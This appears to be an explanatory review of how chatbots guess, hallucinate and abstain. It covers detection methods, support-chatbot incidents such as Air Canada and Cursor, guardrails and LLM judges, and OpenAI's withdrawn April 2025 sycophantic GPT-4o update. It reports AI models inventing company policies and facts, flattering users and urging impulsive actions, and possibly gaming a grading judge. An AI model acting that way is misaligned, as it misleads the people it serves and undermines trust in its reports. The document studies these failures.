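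In the table, Gemini answered more than half the questions correctly while rarely obtaining all the missing facts. Many of the deleted details were therefore probably not decisive, unless Gemini had seen the questions in its training data. If those details weren't decisive, the reward also encourages the small model to request information that doesn't affect the answer.

The same judge model that gave the rewards in training also graded the final tests, so the trained model may have learned to score well with that judge in particular. Decisions on final answers were fairly stable when other judges were used, but this check did not cover the scoring of the model's questions. On the original, complete MedQA questions, the small model's accuracy rose from 65.3% to 93.6% after training on missing information and to 99.2% after training on false claims. Learning to ask questions shouldn't add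 that much medical knowledge, so some of the test material may have overlapped with the training data.

### Reasoning training can work against abstention

AskBench uses reinforcement learning, the same broad technique that developers use to make models reason at length before they answer. Training for reasoning appears to have the opposite effect. Kirichenko and colleagues found that it made models worse at abstaining, by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science, the subjects of that training.

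These 2025 results fit the earlier account of scoring, since a model rewarded only for right answers has little chance to learn that some problems have none. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models often have an internal indication that a problem is unsolvable but answer it anyway. If that is right, the models may need an incentive to act on that indication more than they need better reasoning. AskBench's reward provides one, although Zhao and colleagues did not test it on models built for long reasoning.

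### Longer tasks and needless questions

Wrong assumptions probably do more harm when an AI agent works alone for a long time, because later steps build on earlier ones. *When Search Agents Should Ask* (2026) introduces DiscoBench, a test for agents that search the web. Each task contains one, two or three points of ambiguity. A description may fit several people or things, the facts may differ between versions or dates, "best" may depend on the criteria, or the request may contain a factual mistake. If its guesses were independent, an agent with a 70% chance of guessing each point correctly would get all three points in a task right about a third of the time. The test scores the final answer and the handling of each point, and counts how often the agent asks for clarification.

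In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) address a problem that AskBench seems to have, which is that some missing details may not matter. They took long tasks, including software repairs and office work, and removed information about the goal, constraints, inputs or context to make 285 incomplete versions. They then ran agents on these versions, compared the final results, and classified the gaps as critical to the outcome, leading to differing results, or harmless. This is slower than having a language model predict which details are important, but it identifies the gaps where a question would be wasted.

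Unnecessary questions can cancel out the benefit of asking. Zhao and colleagues also tested their models on IN3, a set of vague and clear tasks for AI agents. Training on missing information raised the share of vague tasks that the small model asked about from 64.7% to 94.1%, but the share of clear tasks it answered directly fell from 100% to 62.5%. The reward has no term for answering a complete question directly, which probably contributed to the drop. Judging by the percentages, the test had only about 17 vague tasks and 8 clear ones, so the results are rough.

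Suppose these rates held for 100 requests, 10 of them vague, and that answering a question takes 1 minute of the user's time while a wrong assumption wastes 10. The trained model would ask about 3 more vague requests than before training, which would save at most 26 minutes. It would also ask about 34 clear ones, which would waste 34 minutes. With 20 vague requests in every 100, it would save up to 53 minutes and waste 30. An operator would therefore need to know how often its users leave out something important before deciding how readily its chatbot should ask.

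## Detecting guesses from repeated answers and from signals inside the model

A chatbot would ask fewer needless questions if there were a reliable sign that it was guessing. One possible sign is that its answer changes when it is asked the same question again. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of sotorasib, a cancer drug. When asked for the drug's target, a model may correctly answer KRAS G12C one time and incorrectly answer KRAS G12D the next.

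The team calls arbitrary errors of this kind confabulations. It published its detection method, semantic entropy, in *Nature* in June 2024, and researchers still compare newer detectors with it. The check that Kalai and colleagues tried on SimpleQA applies the same idea with two answers, the fewest possible.

### How semantic entropy works

A program first collects several answers to the same question, ten in the main experiments, with enough randomness for them to differ. It then groups the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as the same answer. GPT-3.5 made this judgement in the main tests. Finally, the program computes the entropy of the groups, which measures how widely the answers are spread:

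SE = −Σ P(*c*) ln P(*c*),

where P(*c*) is the probability of group *c*. The main version works out P(*c*) from the probabilities that the model gave to the answers in the group. A simpler version uses the share of answers in each group. It needs only the text of the answers, so it works with any chatbot, and it performed about as well.

If ten answers split into groups of 6, 3 and 1, the simpler version gives

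−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.90 nats,

a nat being the unit of entropy for natural logarithms. Ten identical answers give 0, and ten different ones give about 2.30. An operator could set a threshold above which the chatbot abstains, warns the user or runs a search.

The grouping can go wrong. When Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, some answers said 1 October 1998 and others gave only the year. The program treated these as different answers and flagged a correct reply as a confabulation.

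They tested the method on six open models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families, with 400 questions from each of five sets covering trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, Google searches and school mathematics. They withheld the reference passages that came with some questions, because the models made too few errors when given them. They measured accuracy by AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen right answer more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so a score of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss.

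Averaged over the 30 combinations of model and question set, semantic entropy scored 0.790. Entropy computed from the exact wording, without grouping, scored 0.691. Asking the model whether its own answer was true scored 0.698. A classifier trained on the model's hidden states, the numbers its layers compute as they process text, scored 0.687.

Longer replies need an extra step, because two biographies of the same person can both be right but cover different facts. The team had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people and split the text into 150 factual claims. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim would answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three more times. Semantic entropy again identified false claims better than asking the model to check itself.

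### Weaker results on newer models

*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 detectors on 17 data sets, using four open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. On question answering, semantic entropy scored only 0.59 to 0.66, depending on the model. Perplexity, a much simpler measure based on the probabilities of the tokens in a single answer, scored 0.67 to 0.76. On a different benchmark, *BEACON* (2026) reports 0.595 for semantic entropy alone. Combining it with 30 other features raised the score to 0.825 in the best run.

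It is not clear why these scores are so far below the original 0.79. Li and colleagues used different models, collected five answers per question instead of ten, and included multiple-choice questions and questions with a passage to read in their average. No experiment separates the effects of these differences, so an operator would have to test the method on questions that its own chatbot receives.

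### Consistent errors and ambiguous questions

A model that has learned a common misconception may repeat it in all ten answers. The entropy is then 0, as it is for ten correct answers. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this and limit their claim to arbitrary errors.

*The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2025) proves that disagreement between repeated answers is stronger evidence than agreement for questions with exactly one right answer. If a model's probabilities match the 6-3-1 split, it gives the right answer a probability of at most 60%, whichever answer that is. Agreement makes an error unlikely only if the model is accurate on average, and even then a confident error on a single question can go undetected.

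Like the two-answer check, semantic entropy also misses a wrong assumption about an incomplete question if the model makes it every time.

Semantic entropy can also be high when each answer is right under some reading of the question, because the model's interpretation varies. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos, 2026) gives an example from *AmbigQA*: "What is it called when you mix up the letters of a word?" The answer could be "anagram" or "dyslexia", depending on whether the user means a word game or a reading difficulty. Five answers of each kind give an entropy of 0.69. In the paper's tests, error rates rose clearly with semantic entropy on unambiguous questions but changed much less on ambiguous ones.

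Some questions have several right answers. Tomov and colleagues asked for one essential component of the fire triangle, which could be heat, fuel or oxygen, and estimated from text data how often each answer should occur. A model that matched those proportions exactly would never be wrong, but its entropy would be 1.1, higher than for the 6-3-1 split. The detectors they tested did little better than chance on questions like this.

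They also prove that no other formula based only on the spread of answers can solve the problem. Suppose a model gives each of two answers a probability of 50%. Those probabilities are perfect if both answers are right and equally common, but no better than a coin toss if only one is right. Any score computed from the probabilities must be the same in both cases. Their proof concerns questions that need no clarification, but the same reasoning applies when a missing detail causes the spread.

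### Asking again with the detail filled in

Separating ignorance from ambiguity therefore takes extra information, and one way to get it is to change the question. Tang, Tomov and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Clarification?*, use the question "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one. A model might give each name half the time because it knows both films, or because it is unsure who was in the 1967 film. When the question specifies the 1967 film, a model that knows both films should settle on Holloway, while the unsure model will continue to vary its answer.

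Their method, CircleClar, automates this test. The model lists plausible answers several times, and the program pools the lists. For each candidate answer, the model rewrites the question to specify the reading that leads to it, then answers the rewritten question several times. The program keeps a candidate only if it is the most frequent answer and its share reaches a set threshold. The chatbot should abstain if no candidates remain, answer if one remains, and ask the user which reading they mean if several remain.

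The team tested four models, including GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5. CircleClar was the best overall at choosing between answering, asking and abstaining. Simply telling a model to follow the same rule gave little consistent improvement over an ordinary instruction to clarify when necessary. But finding every answer the model knew was hard. With GPT-5.5, CircleClar recovered exactly the right set for only 19.9% of 1,000 *AmbigQA* questions, though mistakes in the reference answers probably caused some of the failures.

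CircleClar can miss confident errors in two cases. First, a model that repeats a falsehood will usually repeat it after the rewrite too. Second, under the rule, a model that knows only the 1967 film should answer "Sterling Holloway" without asking which film the user means. Tang and colleagues correctly argue that such a model has no alternative to offer, but a user who meant the 2016 film still gets a confident error. Naming the assumed film in the answer would help that user.

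The method is also slow. With two candidates and five repeat answers for each, one question takes at least 13 requests to the model: one for the list, two for the rewrites and ten for the answers. *Mind the Ambiguity* (2026) makes a similar point about existing ways to isolate ambiguity, which generate many clarifications or combine several models. It calls for a method fast enough for medical questions.

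Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, tested whether the best detector depends on the cause of the uncertainty. They wrote 539 sets of three related questions: one with a single right answer, one with several acceptable answers and one missing a key detail. A question with several acceptable answers might ask for one of the two main factions in the English Civil War. The three open models they tested usually picked one reading of the incomplete questions and answered that.

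No detector was best in every case. For questions with one right answer, the best methods combined agreement between answers with token probabilities. When several answers were acceptable, token probabilities alone could do better. In the test that included incomplete questions, asking the model to state its confidence worked well, especially with the larger models. An operator would therefore need to know why the model was uncertain before choosing a detector, even though the detector is partly meant to help find that out.

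Staliūnaitė and colleagues first use a program to estimate how likely a question is to be ambiguous. They use that estimate to weight two error predictors, one trained on ambiguous questions and one on clear ones. Using information about ambiguity improved some detectors by more than 10 points on a scale where 0 means rejecting answers at random and 100 means rejecting the wrong ones first.

### Familiar names and a default refusal

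Researchers with access to a model's internals can look for signs of guessing without collecting more answers. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, published in 2025 by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, describes one such sign. According to the summary in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026), the model contains a circuit that produces a refusal by default. When the model processes a familiar name, other internal features become active and suppress the refusal, so the model answers.

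The mechanism fails when a name is familiar but the requested fact is not. The familiar name suppresses the refusal, and the model then invents an answer. Lindsey and colleagues supported this explanation by changing the activity inside the model, which could make it either refuse or invent an answer. The same failure may explain the false titles for Adam Kalai's dissertation, if his name appeared often in the chatbot's training data but the title did not. The experiment did not examine that chatbot.

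This mechanism probably offers little protection against ambiguous questions. "Who played Annie?" contains a familiar name, so the mechanism wouldn't trigger a refusal, even though the user hasn't said which film they mean.

### Directions for abstention and ambiguity

In November 2026, Itai and colleagues looked for internal signals of several reasons to abstain. They wrote pairs of questions that differed in a single phrase. One pair asked when "the film *Casino Royale*" came out and when "the 2006 film *Casino Royale*" came out. Another asked who wrote *Pride and Prejudice* and who wrote *Starlight Reverie*, an invented novel. A third group paired harmful requests with harmless ones.

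For each group, they averaged the model's activations (the numbers computed inside it) over 64 questions that called for abstention, then subtracted the average over the 64 matching questions that did not. The difference is a direction in activation space. Adding it to the activations while the model runs should make the model more likely to abstain, and subtracting it should make abstention less likely.

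This worked in the middle layers of Qwen3-4B, a small open model. The model originally answered "When was the bill introduced to the Pledge of Allegiance?" with the year 1940, but adding the ambiguity direction made it ask which bill the user meant. Random directions had no clear effect. Adding a direction could also make the model abstain on questions it should have answered.

The directions also affected one another. When asked who played a film character who did not exist, the model at first said that it did not recall the character. After the team subtracted the direction for refusing harmful requests, it named a fictional actress, "Emily Lacey". A developer who suppresses refusals to make a chatbot more helpful might also make it invent more facts.

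A direction that changes behaviour may not be a good detector. Itai and colleagues also measured how well the activations separated the two kinds of question by comparing the distance between the groups with the variation within them. The ratio peaked at 2.65 for harmful requests and 1.15 for invented names, but showed no notable rise in the middle layers for ambiguous questions. They tested only Qwen3-4B and one other small model, so results may differ for larger models.

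Other evidence on ambiguity is mixed. Staliūnaitė and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of Llama 3.1 8B. The classifiers detected ambiguous AmbigQA questions with an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.73, compared with 0.54 for semantic entropy. On TriviaQA, the same approach scored only 0.54 to 0.56, no better than semantic entropy. Staliūnaitė and colleagues also question an earlier finding that a few neurons strongly signal ambiguity. That study compared original questions with longer, clarified versions, so the neurons may have responded to differences in wording.

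*Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity* (Nikas, Subramani and Mueller, 2026), also published in November, used ambiguity directions to improve a model's confidence estimates. Adding the directions only weakly affected models' judgements of ambiguity and could cause false alarms. In one example, it led a model to call a question about the birth of the "current Dalai Lama" slightly ambiguous, although it is clear which Dalai Lama is meant.

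The team then developed DART, a training method that allows changes along the ambiguity directions and penalises others. On *AmbigQA*, it produced a large improvement in the calibration of Llama 3.3 70B:

| Method | Calibration error (0 is perfect) |
|---|---|
| Original model | 0.543 |
| Adding ambiguity directions | 0.458 |
| Ordinary further training | 0.127 |
| DART with random directions | 0.136 |
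| DART with ambiguity directions | 0.090 |

Ordinary further training achieved over 90% of DART's improvement, so the ambiguity directions contributed only a small part. DART's answers also overlapped slightly less with the reference answers than the ordinarily trained model's did. Nikas and colleagues say that any conclusion about whether models cleanly represent ambiguity is preliminary. Even a well-calibrated confidence score is a single number, so an operator cannot tell from a low score whether the chatbot should search for a fact or ask the user for one.

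### Accuracy, cost and access

Li and colleagues compared the main kinds of detector under the same conditions. The table gives the range of AUROC scores on question answering across their four models.

| Detector | Access needed | Extra work for each answer | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence stated by the model | Text | A short statement | 0.62–0.68 |
| SelfCheckGPT (contradictions between answers) | Text | Several more answers | 0.63–0.74 |
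| Semantic entropy | Token probabilities | Several more answers | 0.59–0.66 |
| Perplexity | Token probabilities | Very little | 0.67–0.76 |
| Model judges its own answer | Token probabilities | One judgement | 0.68–0.77 |
| SEP | Hidden states | Very little after training | 0.65–0.81 |
| MIND | Hidden states | Very little after training | 0.75–0.78 |
| SAPLMA | Hidden states | Very little after training | 0.74–0.81 |

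SAPLMA is a classifier trained on answers labelled right or wrong. SEP is trained to predict semantic entropy from the hidden states of a single answer, which avoids the extra computation of repeated sampling. MIND needs no human labels and is designed for real-time use, since it reads hidden states while the model is generating text.

A real-time detector could in principle stop an invented name before the user sees it. Li and colleagues judged each response as a whole, so the scores do not show how well MIND would do this. A detector for whole responses could flag a biography without indicating which names the model had invented. Other researchers have built detectors that judge individual names, facts or sentences, but the benchmark does not include them.

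The hidden-state methods have the highest scores, but two of the strongest results may be hard to reproduce in a working chatbot. Li and colleagues trained SAPLMA on one part of each data set and tested it on another. In the 2024 experiments, a similar classifier became less accurate when the type of question changed, whereas semantic entropy needed no training examples. Scores also vary by task, with SAPLMA reaching 0.86 to 0.93 when models had to call software tools but only 0.57 to 0.67 on summaries.

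Access to the model further limits the choice. A developer can read its own model's hidden states, but a company that rents a closed model through an online service usually cannot. If the service does not provide token probabilities either, the company has to rely on the model's stated confidence or on repeated answers. Repeated answers were consistently among the more expensive options in the benchmark.

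None of these evaluations tested a detector on live conversations. Some of the questions came from Google searches, but each stood alone and had a reference answer. In a real conversation, a question may depend on earlier messages and has no reference answer.

False alarms would probably be a bigger problem in live use than the AUROC scores suggest. A detector that scores about 0.77 might catch 70% of wrong answers while flagging 30% of right ones. If 500 of a chatbot's 1,000 answers are wrong, the detector flags 350 wrong answers and 150 right ones. If only 100 are wrong, it flags 70 wrong answers and 270 right ones, so about four in five flags are false alarms. That may be acceptable if a flag only triggers a search, but a guardrail that blocked every flagged answer would mostly withhold right ones.

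## Customer-support chatbots: invented policies and automated checking

Customers exposed two of the best-known errors by support chatbots, one at Air Canada and one at the software company behind Cursor.

On 11 November 2022, the day their grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, which are discounts for people travelling because of a death in the family. According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a British Columbia small-claims decision, the chatbot answered that customers who had "already travelled" could apply for the discount within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer linked to a page on the same website that ruled out applications after the trip.

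Moffatt bought two one-way tickets, for $794.98 and $845.38, and applied for the discount within a week. The airline had still not paid in February 2023, when Moffatt sent it a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. An employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and wrote that the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. A year later, the tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay $812.02, including $650.88 in damages. The airline had argued that it was not liable for information from its chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that a company is responsible for everything on its website, and that customers do not have to check one part of the site against another.

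The chatbot's answer in the Air Canada case may have been fixed text written by an employee. Air Canada never disclosed what kind of chatbot it used, and the exchange took place before the release of ChatGPT. Journalists still often list the case among AI hallucinations.

In April 2025, some users of Cursor, an AI coding assistant, found that switching between computers logged them out, and one asked customer support about it. A chatbot that signed its reply "Sam" said that Cursor allowed "one device per subscription as a core security feature", eWeek reported, but no such policy existed. *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025) describes how the story spread on Reddit and Hacker News, where users reported cancelling their subscriptions.

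The company replied on Reddit about three hours later, according to *A Contact Center Chatbot Invents Company Policies, Now Customers Want Out* (Fisher, 2025). It said that customers could use several machines and that it was investigating whether a recent security change had caused the logouts. It later confirmed that the change was the cause, refunded affected users and began labelling AI-written support replies.

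An automatic check could have caught the Air Canada error by comparing the answer with the linked page. Cursor's error was harder to catch because the company did not yet know why users were being logged out, so it probably had no document that contradicted Sam's answer. To catch it, a check would have had to require a source for every claim. The best available reply was that support didn't know the cause and would ask an engineer.

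### One message through DoorDash's system

The delivery company DoorDash applies a rule of this kind in the support chatbot for its delivery workers, called Dashers. In *Path to high-quality LLM-based Dasher support automation*, Jia, Wang and colleagues at DoorDash (2024) report that the chatbot sometimes gave natural-sounding but wrong answers early on. Engineers often traced these errors to outdated or incorrect information about DoorDash in the model's training data.

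Suppose a DoorDash delivery worker writes, "The customer cancelled. Do I still get paid?" DoorDash's system first condenses the conversation into a short statement of the problem, since people often describe a problem over several messages. It then searches for similar past cases that a help article resolved and adds those articles to the prompt. The language model drafts a reply from the articles and the conversation.

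Before the Dasher sees the draft, a guardrail checks it in up to two stages. First, a low-cost program measures how similar the draft is in meaning to successive passages of the article. If the match is close, the draft passes. If not, a second language model receives the draft, the articles and the conversation history. It judges whether the draft is supported by the articles, fits the conversation and complies with company policy. DoorDash first tried a more sophisticated guardrail, but it was too slow and expensive.

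When a draft fails, the system can write and check another, but each attempt keeps the Dasher waiting. The engineers therefore prefer to pass such conversations to a human agent, which is practical as long as few drafts fail.

A more capable model, called LLM Judge, later grades conversations on correct retrieval, accuracy, language, coherence and relevance to the request. The engineers chose these five aspects after reading thousands of transcripts. They first give the judge open-ended questions, then write narrower questions or simple text rules to track common problems. A human team also reviews a random sample of transcripts and compares its findings with the automatic grades. Depending on the problem, the fix may be a clearer help article, a better search or a new prompt.

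### Two reductions of 90%

Jia and colleagues report that the guardrail reduced hallucinations by 90% and potentially severe compliance issues by 99%, presumably compared with the same chatbot without a guardrail. They don't say how many conversations these figures are based on or who decided what counted as a hallucination. They also give no error rate before or after, so the 90% reduction could be from 20% of replies to 2%, or from 1% to 0.1%.

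DoorDash also does not report how many good replies the guardrail blocked or what share of conversations the chatbot still handled, so part of the reduction may come from the chatbot handling fewer conversations. The company says only that the chatbot helps thousands of Dashers a day.

*A simulation and evaluation flywheel to develop LLM chatbots at scale* (Warne, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reports another 90% reduction, from a different change. Human reviewers of early launches had found the chatbot misreading data fields and suggesting nonexistent policies. The engineers suspected that the raw records in its prompt were distracting it, so they replaced them with a structured summary of the case.

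They built a simulator to find a summary that worked. In it, a language model plays the customer in scenarios drawn from real transcripts, and can push back, ask follow-up questions and demand a human. The simulator runs more than 200 conversations in under five minutes, and a model judge marks each one pass or fail. After dozens of versions, hallucinations in the simulations had fallen by 90%, and this "carried over into production".

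The actual rates are again missing. The test scenarios came from known failures, and the team kept adjusting the chatbot until it did well on them, so the simulated reduction may be larger than in ordinary conversations. Live results would settle this, but Warne and colleagues give no figures for them. The two reductions also can't be multiplied to give 99%, because they have different starting points and may not count the same errors.

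### Operators that published their rates

LinkedIn has published hallucination rates for its support chatbot, but only from simulations. In *Self-evolving Agentic Customer Support System at LinkedIn*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026) replayed 100 support interactions several times each. They counted a response as hallucinated if it contained any factual claim that the retrieved articles did not support. Three simpler retrieval systems hallucinated in 4.8% to 6.2% of responses, and the full system in under 0.1%. A hundred interactions are too few to establish so low a rate for live traffic. In a two-week live test, the system raised the share of product and technical questions resolved without a human from 33.7% to 42.7%. They did not report a hallucination rate for that test.

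The company T-Tech has published more about its chatbot, which answers questions about a referral programme that pays customers for inviting friends. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues, 2026) tested several models on 500 past conversations that an older bot had passed to human staff. A GPT-5.5 judge flagged answers that made unsupported claims, contradicted the evidence or broke a company rule.

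| Model | Answers flagged | Responses that met the customer's need | Requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, before training | 68.6% | 89.0% | 72.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 17.5% | 86.0% | 71.7% |
| Qwen trained on GPT-5.5's examples | 13.6% | 80.4% | 60.2% |
| Qwen trained with rewards (deployed) | 8.6% | 71.5% | 88.9% |

The deployed model had the fewest flagged answers but met the customer's need least often. Its training rewarded it mainly for making claims that evidence supported, and a well-supported answer can still address a question the customer did not ask. The model answered 88.9% of requests, so it could have asked a clarifying question or brought in a human in at most 11.1% of them.

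It still did much better than the older bot, which followed scripted procedures. In an eight-day randomised test, the share of conversations closed without a human rose from 63.3% to 80.8%. A closed conversation may mean the customer gave up, so T-Tech also measured the share of customers who came back within 48 hours, which fell from 34.1% to 28.9%. Experts found at least one error in 9.3% of the new system's conversations they reviewed, compared with 25.9% of the old bot's. In a separate review, the rate of critical errors was 0.7%.

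Stoianov and colleagues also ran a similar check on their own human staff. Of 8,680 factual claims in staff replies, only 74.8% were fully supported by the help articles and customer records available to the chatbot. Many of the others may well have been true, since about half concerned records that the chatbot had only in part or not at all. The check can also miss false claims, because a reply that repeats an outdated article passes.

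### Checking the judge against people

Warne and colleagues argue that a language model acting as a judge can be trusted to catch another model's mistakes because it has an easier job. The chatbot has to handle a whole conversation, while the judge answers one yes-or-no question about it, such as whether the chatbot followed a given policy.

To test each new automated judge, engineers have people label a sample of conversations as passing or failing, and the judge grades the same sample. The engineers compare the two sets of labels, read the judge's explanations where the labels differ, revise its instructions and repeat until the results are good enough.

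Suppose people find hallucinations in 20 of 200 conversations. The judge flags 25 conversations, 15 of them correctly. Its precision is 60% (15 of 25 flags) and its recall is 75% (15 of 20 conversations with hallucinations). DoorDash also uses the F1 score, which weights precision and recall equally and is about 0.67 here.

The judge agrees with people on 185 of the 200 conversations, or 92.5%. That sounds impressive until one notices that a judge that never flagged anything would agree on 180. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement one would expect by chance, given how often each side flags a conversation:

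κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement here is 80%, so κ = (0.925 − 0.80) / 0.20, or about 0.63. The judge that never flags anything scores 0.

An LLM judge in daily use can agree with people barely more than chance would predict. *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline* (2026) examined a telecom system that turns questions into database queries. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with people at a kappa of only 0.04. Better instructions raised it to 0.37 at most, while switching to the open model Qwen3.6-27B raised it to 0.72. Shopify had more success with instructions alone. Repeated revisions raised the kappa of the judges for its assistant Sidekick from 0.02 to 0.61, close to its reported human baseline of 0.69.

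LinkedIn's judge matched human labels on 87% of 100 support chats, but this figure is not corrected for chance agreement. The comparison between versions of the judge is more useful. Agreement fell to 76% without the measure of whether the articles supported the response, and to 67% when the judge gave only one overall score. This supports DoorDash's practice of grading each aspect separately.

People also make labelling mistakes. In *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* (2025), an expert auditor labelled summaries of 522 support cases. A judge based on GPT-4o matched the expert better than ordinary human annotators did on almost every measure. A low kappa may therefore be due to poor human labels, a poor judge, or both.

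Results can also depend on which judge does the grading. Airbnb's *From weeks to a day* recommends relying on a comparison between two systems only if it holds when the judge changes. T-Tech's comparison of its two main training methods held across four judges, although the hallucination rates varied with the judge.

### When the answer fits the wrong question

None of this checking deals well with the Dasher whose customer cancelled. Suppose that Dashers receive full pay if they have already picked up the food and nothing otherwise, with a separate article for each case. This Dasher has picked up the food but doesn't say so in the message. Most similar past cases happened before pickup, so the search returns the article for that case, and the chatbot wrongly replies that the Dasher will not be paid.

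The reply closely matches the retrieved article, so it passes the guardrail's first stage. As DoorDash describes the design, only replies that fail that stage go to the model that reads the conversation history, so this one doesn't reach it. LLM Judge does grade retrieval and relevance, and it might flag the reply's dependence on an unstated fact. But it might equally make the same assumption as the chatbot, as might a person reading the transcript. In that case, all the labels match and kappa is high even if no grader knows what the customer meant, because kappa measures only agreement between graders.

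More context sometimes helps. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026), a study of customer service at the Chinese retailer Alibaba, describes a model that labelled a customer's mood without seeing the full history. It mistook a mild question about a payment function for a complaint, while the human annotators recognised it as neutral.

Support chatbots have an advantage over general chatbots here because the missing fact is often in the company's own records. DoorDash's newer chatbot can look up a delivery's status, so in principle it could find out whether the Dasher had the food without asking them. If the records don't show this, the chatbot can ask the Dasher, or state both rules and let the Dasher pick the one that applies. An answer that states both rules would also be easy to check against the two articles.

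Errors that remain may show up in what customers do next. A Dasher who knows the rule will object, and one who later sees the correct rule may contact support again, so T-Tech's count of returning customers is a useful addition to its judge.

### Incomplete instructions from the operator

Like customers, operators often leave things out when they write a chatbot's standing instructions. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, give the example of a travel chatbot whose instructions ask for a friendly tone and personalised itineraries but don't mention visas. If the model doesn't raise the subject on its own, a traveller could follow an itinerary that meets those instructions and still be refused entry at the border.

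The team drew up 60 plausible requirements for three tasks: giving travel advice, explaining code and writing product descriptions. They wrote prompts that included some requirements and omitted others, then used programs and model judges to check whether the outputs met each requirement. The model judges' verdicts matched people's 95.6% of the time on average.

Models met 41.1% of the omitted requirements in at least 98% of outputs. They did well on general formatting requirements, such as starting with a summary. Of the requirements that apply only in certain situations, such as warning about the weather, they met 22.9% that reliably. Rules about refunds after travel or pay after pickup are also conditional, so an operator should probably not count on a model to guess them.

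Performance on omitted requirements was also less stable. When the team replaced a model with a newer version from the same family, performance fell by more than 20% on 5.9% of the omitted requirements, almost twice the share for stated ones. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o, for example, was 14% less likely than the May version to mention customer-support information. Results for omitted requirements also varied more than twice as much from one prompt to another. An operator can therefore lose a behaviour it unknowingly relied on and never asked for, even when the new model is better overall.

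Writing every requirement into the prompt only partly solves the problem. GPT-4o met single requirements almost every time, but its average fell to 85.0% when one prompt contained 19. Yang and colleagues had better results with a program that tried different combinations of requirements and left out those that the model already met or that distracted it. On prompts for a Llama model, this raised accuracy by 3.8% and shortened the prompts by more than 40%. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may cope better with long instructions. The study used synthetic prompts and did not follow any chatbot in use.

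The practical advice is to keep a list of all known requirements, whether or not they appear in the prompt, and to test all of them after each change of prompt or model. DoorDash does much of this. In its 2024 system, every prompt change triggered a series of tests, a prompt that failed could not go live, and engineers added a test for each new problem they found. By 2026 it had more than 50 automatic evaluations, which it runs before releasing a change and on live conversations afterwards.

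Tests that run only when the prompt changes would miss a supplier's update to the model behind the chatbot, so they also need to run on a schedule. The judge needs scheduled checks too. *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline* warns that some commercial models have no dated version number, so a judge's agreement with people can change without notice.

Tests also cover only the failures someone has thought of. Cursor would probably not have thought to test for an invented limit of one device per subscription. DoorDash's engineers learned that their chatbot was suggesting non-existent policies after people read its conversations, and then wrote an automatic test for the problem.

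## The April 2025 ChatGPT update: what user ratings can and cannot correct

Reading conversations, as DoorDash's reviewers did, is harder for ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users in April 2025. Staff could read only a tiny share of its conversations. OpenAI also collects thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies from users. That month, it released an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, that used these ratings as an extra reward in training. It withdrew the update within days because the model flattered people.

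The updated model agreed with users too much, a fault known as sycophancy. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions, but does not say that it got more facts wrong. The episode is relevant to confident errors because a rating records whether a user liked an answer, and a user who doesn't notice an error may like a wrong answer as much as a right one.

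### How the update passed its tests

In the last stage of ChatGPT's training, several reward signals score the model's replies on such things as correctness, safety and whether users like them. The April update added a signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

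An example with invented numbers shows how an added signal can do this. Suppose a user describes a bad business plan. The main signal scores a reply that points out the flaw at 0.8 and one that praises the plan at 0.5, while the ratings signal scores them at 0.5 and 0.9. If ratings make up 30% of the reward, the critical reply scores higher, 0.71 to 0.62. If they make up 50%, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.70 to 0.65.

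Before the release, tests on stored prompts generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new model in a live comparison seemed to like it. Some of the experts who chatted with the model said that it "felt" slightly off. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but no release test measured it. OpenAI released the model because of the good results and later called this "the wrong call".

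The live comparison was weaker evidence than it seemed. Its measures included thumbs ratings and users' preferences between replies, so it partly measured what the new reward had trained the model to do. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophantic models as exploiting evaluators' quirks "to look preferable, rather than actually improving the responses". A test based on the same evaluators' preferences is unlikely to detect this behavior.

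OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that users complained the model had become obsequious. By 27 April OpenAI clearly saw the problem, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

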